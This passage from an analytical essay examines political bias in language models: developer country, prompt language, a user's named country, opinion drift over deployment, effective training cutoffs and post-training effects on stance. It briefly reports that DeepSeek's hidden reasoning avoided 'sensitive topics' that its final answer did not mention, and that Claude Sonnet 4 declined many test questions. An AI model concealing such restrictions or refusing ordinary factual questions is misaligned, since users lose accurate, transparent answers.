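### The developer's country

A model's answers can differ between countries because of who made it, which language the user writes in, or which country the user mentions. Chen and colleagues gave the models each parliament's motions in that parliament's own language, so the language and the country changed together. Osman and colleagues translated every post into English, which kept the language constant. Neither team set out to isolate the developer's effect.

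Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, compared 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. They asked each model to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, as an ordinary user might, instead of giving it a political questionnaire. The prompts were in whichever of the six official United Nations languages the model supported (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). They then gave the model each of its descriptions in a new conversation and asked it to rate how the writer seemed to feel about the person, from very negative to very positive.

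Western models gave relatively favourable descriptions of people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. The clearest contrast was between American models writing in English and Chinese models writing in Chinese. The American models described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably, while the Chinese models described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably, with some exceptions. Both the developer and the language differ in this comparison, so it's unclear how much each contributes. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so some of the differences may come from some models giving higher ratings than others.

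Models from the same country also differ. Among the American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to people with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok favoured advocates of national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. The OpenAI and Anthropic models resembled Grok more than Gemini. In China, Baidu's model leaned towards domestic priorities and Alibaba's was more international. Buyl and colleagues think this difference may reflect the markets the two companies are targeting.

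Other studies found that a developer's country affects a model's answers more on some subjects than on others. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 disputed issues. Five of the questions concerned China's treatment of minorities, its rule in Tibet and its conduct in the South China Sea. In English, DeepSeek sided with the Chinese government on all five, and most of the other models opposed it on most of them.

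Yet a Chinese model doesn't automatically prefer China's leader. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) had four models rate six world leaders from 1 to 5 on several policy areas. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, and higher still in simplified Chinese, but it consistently rated Emmanuel Macron above him. Mistral, a French model, did not particularly favor Macron.

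Chang and colleagues suggest that models pick up attitudes from their training text, which in DeepSeek's case includes a lot of English, and that developers' restrictions then change which attitudes appear in the models' answers. DeepSeek's written reasoning before it rated Xi routinely mentioned avoiding "sensitive topics" such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, though its final answer didn't mention them. This is fairly direct evidence of a restriction, but it is much harder to tell why a model rates Macron favourably.

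Tijl De Bie, one of Buyl's co-authors, concludes from such differences that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved", as he told Dolan (2026) in an interview for *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*. His conclusion is persuasive for neutrality in the abstract but too strong for the neutrality gap, which has a definite value once someone specifies a public, a date and a scale. People can still dispute which public to choose.

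### The language of the prompt

To separate the effect of language from that of the developer, a study has to vary each while holding the other constant. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, did this with two American and two Chinese models. They took 30 issues about the United States from Chinese news and 30 about China from American news. They inserted each issue into 100 everyday writing requests, such as a letter to a boss or the plot of a novel, with three framings and in both languages, which gave 36,000 prompts per model. Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified each text on a five-point scale from entirely positive about the issue to entirely negative, with a separate category for refusals.

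The table shows the percentage of texts at the two ends of the scale for issues about China.

| Model | Entirely positive, English | Entirely positive, Chinese | Entirely negative, English | Entirely negative, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (US) | 6.0 | 22.1 | 11.9 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | 7.0 | 16.7 | 20.2 | 14.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 10.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3 (China) | 6.3 | 29.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 |

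Both American models wrote more texts that were entirely positive in Chinese than either Chinese model wrote in English. So a user may notice less change when switching from ChatGPT to DeepSeek in English than when staying with ChatGPT and switching to Chinese.

Lim and Röttger measured how much answers differed by language and by the developer's country using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of answers have the same distribution and rises as the distributions diverge. The average over all issues was 0.0663 between languages and 0.0559 between the American and Chinese models. Answers differed more by language on many issues about China, such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance, and more by the developer's country on several issues about the United States, such as its influence in Latin America. Lim and Röttger present the differences between developers as descriptive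 rather than causal, because the models also differ in their training data and much else.

Changing the language does not always shift models in the same direction either. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Same Model, Different Politics?*, gave five models the official English and Spanish versions of the Political Compass Test. On the economic axis, which runs from −10 to 10, GPT-3.5 scored 1.05 points further right in Spanish than in English and Qwen 0.59 points further right, but GPT-4o scored 0.28 points further left. On the social axis, GPT-5.2 was 0.58 points more libertarian in Spanish, while Qwen was 0.38 points more authoritarian. Mistral's shifts were too small to distinguish from chance on either axis. Every model's average score was still economically left-wing and socially libertarian in both languages.

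These shifts are small compared with the whole scale but large compared with the differences between models. GPT-3.5's economic shift was 88 per cent of the average distance between the three OpenAI models in English, and it moved the model from the left of GPT-4o in English to its right in Spanish. Part of the change may come from the questionnaire, since a translated statement can be milder or harsher than the original. There were also shifts in French, including a move of 2.24 points to the right for GPT-3.5.

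Language can matter much more when a question asks a model to pick a side between two countries. Alali and colleagues translated questions on seven disputes into the languages of both parties and put them to seven of the nine models in their study. In 18 of the 49 combinations of model and dispute (36.7 per cent), the model switched sides when the language changed. GPT-4o mini, for example, favoured Greece in the dispute over the Aegean islands when asked in Greek, and Turkey when asked in Turkish. When asked in English, all nine models favoured Greece.

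Alali and colleagues suggest that a model prompted in Turkish draws more heavily on Turkish texts, which tend to support the Turkish position. This is plausible but untested, since they couldn't inspect the training data. If they are right, users who write in their own country's main language are more likely to see that country's case, and neither the Greek nor the Turkish user will learn that the other got a different answer.

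### The country that a user mentions

A user's language is a poor guide to their country. Spanish is the main language of about twenty countries, with very different party systems. Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave their models political roles from Argentina, such as Peronist and libertarian, which would mean little to a voter in Madrid. English is an even poorer guide, since a question in English could come from Lagos, Dublin or Dallas.

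Users can solve this by naming a country, but the name itself can change how a model judges a case. In *Poli-Bias*, some models challenged the premise of a scenario when it involved one country and accepted it when it involved another. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) tested for the same weakness using historical events on which American, British, Soviet and Chinese accounts conflict. Models favoured particular national accounts. Swapping the countries' labels sometimes increased the bias, and sometimes the models detected an inconsistency. Simple instructions to avoid bias had a limited effect.

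The country a user asks about may not be the one they live in. An American student asking about Norwegian oil policy wants to know what Norwegians disagree about, but doesn't necessarily want an answer centred on Norwegian opinion. None of the studies above varied the user's country while keeping the language and the question the same. They show that models react to the countries in a prompt, but not whether a model told "I live in Norway" would move towards the Norwegian centre or towards a foreigner's stereotype of it.

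The developer, the language and the country mentioned all affect *m*, the model's position. Even if developers removed these three effects, so that every user got the same answer, the gap between *m* and the public's centre, *c*, would still vary between countries because *c* does.

### One answer in three countries

Suppose a developer adjusts a model to match one country's public exactly. The table shows how that model would compare with the public in other countries. It uses average attitudes to abortion and homosexuality in Andorra in 2005 and in Albania and Algeria in 2002, measured on Malka and colleagues' scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right).

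| Model matched to | Gap in Andorra | Gap in Albania | Gap in Algeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andorra (*m* = 0.271) | 0 | −0.542 | −0.673 |
| Albania (*m* = 0.813) | +0.542 | 0 | −0.131 |
| Algeria (*m* = 0.944) | +0.673 | +0.131 | 0 |

A model at the Andorran centre is to the left of Albanians by more than half the scale and to the left of Algerians by two thirds of it. A model matched to Albania would suit Algerians fairly well but would be far to the right of Andorrans.

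A compromise can reduce the worst gap but not eliminate it. If two publics have centres *c*₁ and *c*₂, any single position is at least |*c*₁ − *c*₂| / 2 from one of them. For Andorra and Algeria that is 0.673 / 2, or about 0.34. A model at the halfway point, about 0.61, would be 0.34 to the right of the average Andorran and 0.34 to the left of the average Algerian. Only a model that answers differently in each country could have a gap of zero in all three.

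Giving both sides equal space doesn't remove the difference either. With Algeria's average at 0.944, at most 11 per cent of Algerians could have scored 0.5 or lower, even if everyone else scored 1, since (1 − 0.944) / 0.5 = 0.112. A reply that gave equal space to a permissive view would therefore give half its space to a view held by at most one Algerian in nine. Andorra's average of 0.271 means that many people there, and perhaps most, held such a view, so the same reply would be much closer to the actual debate.

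### Why there is no world centre

A company with users everywhere might prefer to use the average of all countries as a single centre for everyone. That average depends heavily on how the countries are weighted. Weighting Andorra, Albania and Algeria equally gives a centre of (0.271 + 0.813 + 0.944) / 3 = 0.676. Weighting them by their populations at the time of the surveys, roughly 80,000, 3 million and 31 million, gives about 0.93, close to Algeria's own 0.944.

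Neither equal weights nor population weights produce a neutral world centre. Weighting countries equally gives an Andorran hundreds of times as much influence as an Algerian. Weighting them by population gives India and China more than a third of the total weight and Norway less than a thousandth, so a model could closely match the world centre and still be far from Norwegian opinion on every issue. A company could instead weight countries by their number of users, but then the centre would move whenever the product became popular somewhere new, even if nobody changed their mind.

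Many issues also have no worldwide opinion to average. Alali and colleagues' list includes the Aegean islands, Kashmir, and the kafala system, which ties migrant workers in the Gulf states to a sponsor. If a pollster asked Peruvians about the Aegean islands, most of the answers would be guesses. Catalan independence shapes the Spanish party system, but the Norwegian system has no equivalent issue.

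Limiting a global test to topics that people discuss everywhere favours countries that are already prominent. Buyl and colleagues included only people with a Wikipedia summary in all six UN languages, to ensure that they were known worldwide. Relative to world population, the resulting list has too many Westerners, particularly Americans, and too few Africans. It also leaves out politicians who matter greatly in one country but are unknown outside it.

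People in some countries cannot say freely what they think. Osman and colleagues have no posts from China or North Korea, where the authorities block X, and they dropped Ethiopia, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Tunisia for having too few suitable posts. Surveys can reach people who don't post, but where criticizing the government is dangerous, some will give the approved answer. A pollster then measures what people consider safe to say, and the centre of those answers may differ from the centre of their actual views.

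Interviewing more people won't correct the bias in a poll if they all have the same reason to hide their views. China has about 17 per cent of the world's population. If its true centre on an issue could be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, the population-weighted world centre could be anywhere in a band 0.17 wide, even if pollsters had measured every other country perfectly.

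## How far does public opinion move while a model is in use?

Even if a model matches a country's political centre at release and never changes, a gap can open between them as public opinion shifts. The size of the gap depends on how long the model stays in use and how fast opinion on each issue changes.

### From training cutoff to retirement

Anthropic lists its models' withdrawal dates in *Model deprecations* and publishes their training cutoffs separately. OpenAI announces when models will leave its API, and its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* covers withdrawals from ChatGPT. The cutoff for GPT-5.1 comes from *GPT5_1*, a page in Koog's developer documentation. The table counts the time from the end of the cutoff month to the withdrawal date.

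| Model | Training cutoff | Withdrawal | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | January 2026 | 28 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | August 2023 | April 2026 | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | October 2025 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | July 2024 | February 2026 | 19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | November 2024 | February 2026 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | March 2025 | June 2026 | 15 |
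| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | November 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | January 2027 (announced) | 17 |
| GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT | September 2024 | March 2026 | 17 |
| GPT-5.1 in the API | September 2024 | April 2027 (announced) | 30 |

The median for the nine Claude models is 17 months. GPT-5.1 lasted about as long in ChatGPT, but firms that built products on it can keep using it for another year. OpenAI likewise dropped GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026 but won't shut it off in the API until December 11, 2026, about 26 months after its cutoff. Some customers may keep a model longer, since Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

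Part of this time passes before anyone can use the model. The API version of GPT-5.1 is dated November 13, 2025, and its newest training text was more than 13 months old by then. The delay can be much shorter. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, that model has a cutoff of June 2026 and came out on September 1.

### American opinion on immigration, 2021 to 2026

Opinion on some issues can change greatly in seventeen months. Gallup, an American polling company, has asked the same question since 1965: "should immigration be kept at its present level, increased or decreased?" The table uses the figures in Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026) and calculates a political centre from them by counting "increased" as −1, "decreased" as +1, and "present level" or no opinion as 0. The last column gives the neutrality gap for a hypothetical model that always recommends the present level (*m* = 0).

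| Year | Increased | Present level | Decreased | Centre (*c*) | Gap if *m* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 33% | 35% | 31% | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| 2022 | 27% | 31% | 38% | +0.11 | −0.11 |
| 2023 | 26% | 31% | 41% | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| 2024 | 16% | 25% | 55% | +0.39 | −0.39 |
| 2025 | 26% | 38% | 30% | +0.04 | −0.04 |
| 2026 | 31% | 35% | 29% | −0.02 | +0.02 |

The 2026 poll of 1,001 adults has a margin of error of 4 points, so the small change since 2025 could be chance. The share who wanted less immigration fell by 25 points between 2024 and 2025, which is too much to be chance. The change is even more abrupt if the centre is the median person instead of the average, because the median American wanted less immigration in 2024 and the present level a year later.

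Between 2021 and 2026, opinion moved a long way right and then all the way back, so comparing only those two years would show no change. A model released in the middle of that period could have looked biased or balanced depending on the month it was tested.

Opinion on the same issue can also change little for years. The share wanting a decrease was 35 per cent in both June 2012 and June 2019, and it never went above 41 per cent in between. At other times, opinion can shift faster than any developer releases models. Between June and October 2001, a period that includes the September 11 attacks, that share rose from 41 to 58 per cent.

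### Same-sex marriage and Canadian immigration

Support for same-sex marriage in the United States has moved much more slowly. Gallup asks whether the law should recognise these marriages as valid, with the same rights as traditional ones. In 1996, 27 per cent of adults said yes, and according to Fortune (2026) support then rose steadily to a peak of around seven in ten. FOX 7 Austin's *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows* (2026) reports 65 per cent in May 2026, six points below the peak of 2022 and 2023. The "new low" is relative to recent years, and support is still more than double its 1996 level.

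Opinion on immigration moves quickly outside the United States too. The Environics Institute, a polling organisation in Toronto, asks Canadians whether they agree that "Overall there is too much immigration to Canada". Agreement rose by 17 points from 2022 to 2023 and by 14 points the next year (Canadian Filipino Net, 2024). It reached 58 per cent in 2024, so it had been about 27 per cent in 2022. The Japan Times (2024) called this the first clear majority since 1998. The figure was 56 per cent in 2025 (Environics Institute, *Canadian public opinion about immigration and refugees*, 2025) and 48 per cent in 2026 (Asian Pacific Post, *Immigration Backlash Eases as Worker Shortages Mount*, 2026).

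The next table scales the change in each series to 17 months, the median time between a Claude model's cutoff and its retirement. This assumes that opinion in each series moved at a steady pace.

| Series | Period | Change (points) | Change per 17 months (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, wants immigration decreased | 2021–2024 | +24 | +11 |
| US, wants immigration decreased | 2024–2026 | −26 | −18 |
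| Canada, too much immigration | 2022–2024 | +31 | +22 |
| Canada, too much immigration | 2024–2026 | −10 | −7 |
| US, supports same-sex marriage | 1996–2022 | +44 | +2 |
| US, supports same-sex marriage | 2023–2026 | −6 | −3 |

Public opinion on same-sex marriage changes so little while a model is in use that a single ordinary poll could not detect the change. Opinion on immigration can change enough in that time to turn a minority view into a majority one. These examples were chosen for their contrast, so they show the range of speeds rather than what is typical.

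### Different questions, different centres

Comparisons over time are reliable only if the question stays the same. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Most Americans Disagree with Trump and the Republican Base on Immigration Policies* reports a survey that asked specifically about legal immigration. Between 2024 and 2025, the share who wanted it kept at its present level or increased rose from 66 to 77 per cent. On Gallup's question, which doesn't separate legal from illegal immigration, the equivalent share rose from 41 to 64 per cent. The rise in the Chicago Council survey was about half as large, perhaps because some of Gallup's respondents had illegal immigration in mind.

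In December 2025, YouGov found that 38 per cent of Americans wanted the number of legal immigrants reduced or cut to zero. Gallup's figure in June was 30 per cent, but the difference could come entirely from the wording of the questions, so it doesn't establish a swing to the right. A single result can also be reported in ways that give opposite impressions. Stanford Public Pulse's *Legal Immigration* points out that, in Gallup's 2025 figures, 64 per cent wanted immigration kept the same or increased and 68 per cent wanted it kept the same or decreased.

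Canadian polls from autumn 2026 differ more sharply. In the Environics survey, as many people disagreed as agreed that there was too much immigration. Days later, Omid (2026) reported in *Majority of Canadians want lower immigration levels in 2027, poll shows* that most people in another poll wanted lower levels the following year and only 8.4 per cent wanted higher ones. A model whose answers matched opinion in the first poll would be left of centre when judged against the second.

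### The public as a thermostat

Some of these reversals are predictable. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, argued that people judge policy much as a thermostat responds to a room's temperature. When policy falls short of what they want, they ask for more, and when it overshoots, they ask for less. In his model, the public's relative preference *R* is the difference between its preferred level of policy, *P*\*, and the actual level, *P*:

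*R* = *P*\* − *P*, and so Δ*R* = Δ*P*\* − Δ*P*

Suppose the public wants 60 units of some policy and the government provides 50. The difference, *R*, is +10, and polls show demand for more. If the government then raises the level to 65, *R* becomes −5 and polls show demand for less, although nobody's preferred level has changed.

Wlezien tested the model on American surveys that asked whether the government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount. He measured net support for more spending as the "too little" share minus the "too much" share, and compared changes in it with the money Congress approved from 1977 to 1991. Each extra percentage point of growth in defence funding was associated with a drop of about 2.7 points in net support for more defence spending. To separate this drop from changes in *P*\*, he controlled for Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union, which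 made them want a bigger defence budget.

Wlezien found an effect of only 0.18 points for social programmes, and that was for total social spending. People mostly didn't react to the budgets of individual programmes such as education or health, probably because they heard little about them. He had just fifteen years of data, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain, but the contrast fits the idea that people can only react to policy they know about.

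Recent opinion on immigration roughly follows this pattern. Canada's government sharply cut its immigration targets in autumn 2024, and the share of Canadians who agreed that there was too much immigration fell by ten points over the next two years. In the United States, the share of Republicans who wanted less immigration fell from 88 per cent in 2024 to 48 per cent in 2026. Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong* suggests that some Republicans softened after their party took office and began aggressive enforcement, because they felt the government was dealing with the problem.

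Other explanations are possible in both countries. Gallup also mentions changes in political messaging, and Republicans may be happier with any policy under a Republican president. *Affordability vs. tariffs* (Parkin, 2026) reports that the share of Canadians satisfied with the country's direction rose by 15 points between 2024 and 2026. This better mood could have softened views on immigration without any change in policy.

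Not every issue behaves this way. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues divide issues into three types. Partisan issues follow the thermostatic pattern, issues of cultural shift follow long trends as a society's values change, and nonpartisan issues need a separate model. Same-sex marriage looked like a clear case of cultural shift until about 2023. The six-point decline in support is too small to show whether the trend has paused or the issue is becoming more partisan.

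If a shift in public opinion is thermostatic, it may soon reverse, leaving a model that followed it wrong in the other direction. A model set to the 2024 American centre of +0.39 would have been 0.35 to the right of the public a year later.

The thermostat also means that a model needs up-to-date information about government policy. Suppose a model recommends 60 units of the policy in the example above, exactly what the public wants. While the government provides 50, the public wants more and the model recommends more. Once the government provides 65, the public wants less, and the model will recommend less if it has the new figure. If it still uses the old figure of 50, it will keep recommending more, and its outdated information will look like a political slant.

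### When the average stays still

Public opinion can change a lot even when the average barely changes. Between 2024 and 2025, overall agreement that Canada had too much immigration fell by only 2 points, but the views of different parties' supporters diverged.

| Canadians who agree there is too much immigration | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 58% | 56% |
| Conservative supporters | 80% | 82% |
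| Liberal supporters | 45% | 40% |
| NDP supporters | 36% | 30% |

The gap between Conservative and Liberal supporters grew from 35 to 42 points, which the Environics Institute describes as the largest partisan divide it has recorded. Agreement fell by 20 points in Manitoba and Saskatchewan but rose by 4 in neighbouring Alberta.

This is polarisation around an almost unchanged average, so the neutrality gap barely changes. A model at the centre stays there, but fewer people share its position, and a reply that covers both sides has to include a wider range of views. Definitions of balance based on each side's approval, or on covering the range of views, should be more sensitive to this change than the gap is.

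The public can also change which issues it cares about. Environics asks people to name the most important problem facing Canadians, without suggesting any answers. In 2025, 10 per cent named Donald Trump and American policy, a new answer that year. Another 7 per cent named immigration, a small share but the highest the survey has recorded for that answer. Among Conservative supporters, the share naming immigration rose from 7 to 16 per cent. Concern about immigration was therefore rising in the same year that opinion about its level stopped changing.

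### The gap across many issues

To include salience, the neutrality gap has to cover more than one issue. With a salience weight *w* for each issue, the overall gap *G* is the weighted sum of the gaps on single issues:

*G* = Σ *w*(*m* − *c*)

Let 0 mark the earlier date and 1 the later one. Adding and subtracting Σ *w*₁(*m*₀ − *c*₀) in the expression for *G*₁ − *G*₀ splits the change into two parts:

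Δ*G* = Σ *w*₁(Δ*m* − Δ*c*) + Σ Δ*w*(*m*₀ − *c*₀)

The first sum contains changes in the model's positions (Δ*m*) and in the public's (Δ*c*), weighted by how much people now care about each issue (its salience). The second contains changes in salience, multiplied by the initial gaps. The formula is exact.

As an illustration with invented numbers, take an unchanged model at *m* = 0 on two issues, where higher numbers are further right.

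| | Centre before | Centre after | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | +0.1 | +0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Issue 2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

1. Before, the gap is 0.5 × (0 − 0.1) + 0.5 × (0 + 0.1) = 0.
2. After, it is 0.7 × (0 − 0.3) + 0.3 × (0 + 0.1) = −0.18, so the model is now to the left of the public.
3. The part due to opinion is 0.7 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.14.
4. The part due to salience is 0.2 × (−0.1) + (−0.2) × (+0.1) = −0.04.

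If the weights had changed and opinion had not, the gap would still have gone from 0 to −0.04. The model would have moved off centre even though neither it nor anyone in the public had changed position. This can happen because the original zero was the sum of two errors that cancelled out. Averaging the gaps without their signs would have revealed these errors, giving 0.10 before and 0.24 after.

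Developers can't count on errors on different issues cancelling out. Wlezien found that support for spending on cities, education, the environment, health and welfare generally rose and fell together, while support for defence spending tended to move the opposite way. In left-right terms, these are all moves in the same direction. When opinion moves right on one issue, it is therefore likely to move right on others, and the gaps between an unchanged model and public opinion will open the same way.

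The split between opinion and salience depends partly on the method. Weighting the opinion shift by the old weights and the salience change by the new gaps gives −0.10 for opinion and −0.08 for salience, and the total is still −0.18. Anyone who reports the split should say which method they used, especially when both opinion and salience have changed a lot.

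## What does a training cutoff fix in place?

If a model's weights don't change after release, it keeps the political positions it learned in training. The training cutoff is only the date of the newest text. Most of the pretraining text is older, and the example answers, ratings and written rules used in post-training have their own dates, so polls from the cutoff month may be the wrong comparison for some of the model's positions.

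### Stated and effective cutoffs

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, distinguish a model's stated cutoff from its effective cutoff for a given source, which is the date of the version the model matches best. A model can have several effective cutoffs, because it may match Wikipedia as of one date and a newspaper as of another. For Wikipedia, they collected versions of about 5,000 heavily edited articles for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then looked for the month whose versions gave each model the lowest perplexity, a measure that is lower the better a model predicts a text.

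For RedPajama, an open model, that month was in mid-2019, although its training data included a full copy of Wikipedia from 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched the data and found that over 80 per cent of its Wikipedia articles were older versions. Many came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, because even a new crawl collects a lot of old text. Software that removes duplicates also misses copies that differ only slightly.

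By contrast, the models' predictions got worse for New York Times articles published from early 2020 onwards, when the models' newest web data ended, so the effective cutoff for these articles matched the stated one. A model could therefore have up-to-date news about an election in its training data and still describe the parties in the words of a much older encyclopedia article.

The Wikipedia method may exaggerate how far behind a model is. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) instead examines which verb a model predicts after a phrase such as "In 2021 there". If "was" and "were" are more likely than "is", "are" and "will", the model treats 2021 as past. The model's implied current year is the first year for which the present and future forms are more likely.

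| Model | Training data ends | Best match on Wikipedia | Year implied by verb tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2020 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |

Across 13 base models, the verb test missed the true cutoff by an average of 0.85 years and the Wikipedia test by 2.71 years. The verb test still gave too early a year for eight of the 13 models. Neither test measures political opinion, but both suggest that the period a model most reflects is usually earlier than its stated cutoff.

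Most companies don't give outsiders the word probabilities that these methods need. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events since 2021, such as the date of an actor's death. A second model scored the answers from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looked for dates when the average score dropped. Grok 4 scored about 1.7 until late 2024, in line with its stated cutoff of November 2024. The score for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B dropped in September 2023, ten months before its stated cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's score dropped twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024.

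Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Sonnet 4's first drop may mark the end of an initial phase of training. That is doubtful, because in their results five models from four companies show drops within the same eight days of February 2023. Shared web data, or harder questions after that date, would better explain the timing. Sonnet 4 also declined nearly half the questions about the period between its two drops, which makes its results harder to interpret.

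A test is more reliable than asking a model for its cutoff. Grok 4 gave its cutoff as November 2023, a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021. Some companies publish no cutoff date, so *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, infers the missing cutoffs from release dates.

### What a mixture of years does to the centre

The last months before a cutoff are thinly covered partly because people go on writing about an event for years afterwards. A simple model shows what this could do to a political position. Let *a*(*t*) be the share of the relevant training text that comes from year *t*, and suppose that the model's position is the average of the public's past centres, weighted by those shares:

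*m* = Σ *a*(*t*) × *c*(*t*)

In Gallup's figures, the American centre on immigration was −0.02, +0.11, +0.15 and +0.39 in 2021 to 2024. With equal amounts of text from each year, *m* is +0.16, so the model is 0.23 to the left of the 2024 public before anyone has used it. But by 2025 the centre had fallen back to +0.04. The same model would then be 0.12 to the right of the public, while one that matched 2024 exactly would be 0.35 to the right.

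Old text therefore makes a model slow to follow changes in opinion. This is a disadvantage when the change lasts but an advantage when opinion swings back. Real models don't average polls, though. People who write a lot contribute far more of the training text, and post-training can override the result.

### Old facts that win over new ones

A model can learn a new fact and still answer with the old one. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, which changed the correct answer to thousands of questions. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models which province certain old addresses now belong to. At least 20 models had learned about the reform, meaning that they gave the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned the reform.

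When the question didn't mention the reform or a date, 14 of those 20 models gave the new province alone in at most 11 per cent of their answers. Adding only "as of" and a recent month raised that share to 100 per cent for six of the 20. Recent models still show this tendency, though it is weaker in some. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the new province alone 52 per cent of the time without a hint.

Giving the date in the system prompt helped much less than giving it in the question. When the system prompt contained today's date and step-by-step reasoning was off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68 to 100 per cent of answers. When the date was in the question and reasoning was on, seven of eight models never gave only the old province.

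The wording of a question can also affect which period the answer reflects. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 mostly used the old map when a question contained an old address, but put the new province first when the question used a ward's new name. If political questions work the same way, a question that uses terms from an earlier debate may get an answer that reflects that debate. This is only a conjecture, because questions about provinces don't involve left or right positions.

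The tests of the current year point to a similar split. When van Adrichem and colleagues put a different year in the prompt, the year that models stated changed in 94.6 per cent of cases, but the year implied by their verbs changed in only 1.7 per cent. So a chatbot that correctly gives today's date may still write about politics as if it were an earlier period.

### Post-training has its own dates

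Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Even this comparatively small amount of text can change a model's apparent date. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked the smaller OLMo 2 model for the current year in ten different ways. After pretraining, its average answer was 2011. After fine-tuning, it always gave 2023, the year that occurred most often in the fine-tuning data.

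Fine-tuning can also set a model's political stance. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested four small Llama 3 and Qwen3 models repeatedly while training them. The tests used 550 questions on 11 topics, including "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and the models answered each question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each reply supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. The researchers averaged these probabilities to track each model's stance on each topic over the course of training.

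They compared two public sets of example answers. Training on WildChat, which contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the probability of a neutral reply on immigration by 0.38 in the smaller Llama model, with most of the change coming in the first tenth of the training. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, barely changed neutrality but raised support for immigration by 0.15. The results resembled the examples, since 72.3 per cent of the relevant ones in WildChat were neutral and 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive, although neither set was mainly intended to teach political views.

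The next stage is preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it changes stances little when developers use standard datasets. This slightly understates the changes they measured, since one algorithm raised support on climate change by 0.27, but most changes were smaller. A plausible reason is that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take the same political stance and differ in length, tone or style.

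To check this explanation, the researchers made 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. Training on these pairs with DPO, an algorithm that makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, raised the smaller Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53. PPO, which penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, left that support almost unchanged. Preference tuning can therefore change a model's stance if the paired answers differ politically and the algorithm lets the model move far enough from its starting point.

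This fits Tam's comparison of Llama 3.1 before and after post-training, in which the balanced manner appeared only afterward. Bhatia and colleagues did not vary the pretraining text, so pretraining may still matter. Companies also use private datasets much larger and more varied than WildChat or Alpaca.

Post-training does not always bring a model closer to the present, even though developers do it last. People who rate answers in 2026 will bring views from 2026, but example answers can be older than the pretraining text. WildChat's neutral replies came from GPT-3.5, whose newest version has a cutoff of September 2021 in the list that *ORQA* uses. A developer who fine-tunes a new model on those replies trains it to give neutral answers to the kinds of questions that GPT-3.5 answered neutrally.

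Written rules also reflect the time when they were written. OpenAI writes its Model Spec for no more than three months ahead, but its models stay in use for much longer. If the rules or the reference answers treat a question as settled, a model trained on them may keep giving one-sided answers after the question becomes controversial again. Updating the document doesn't affect that model unless the company retrains it or puts the new rule in its prompt.

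### Which period's opinions do models match?

The broadest comparison between models and opinion at different dates uses the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world about politics, religion and ethics since 1981. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) asked eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, what percentage of people would choose each answer to a question. This measures a model's estimate of opinion, which may differ from the position it takes in its replies.

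For each question, the researchers calculated the Wasserstein distance between the model's percentages and a country's. This is the smallest total movement, in answer steps, that turns one distribution into the other. With *W* for the distance and *N* for the number of possible answers, the score is:

alignment = 1 − *W* / (*N* − 1)

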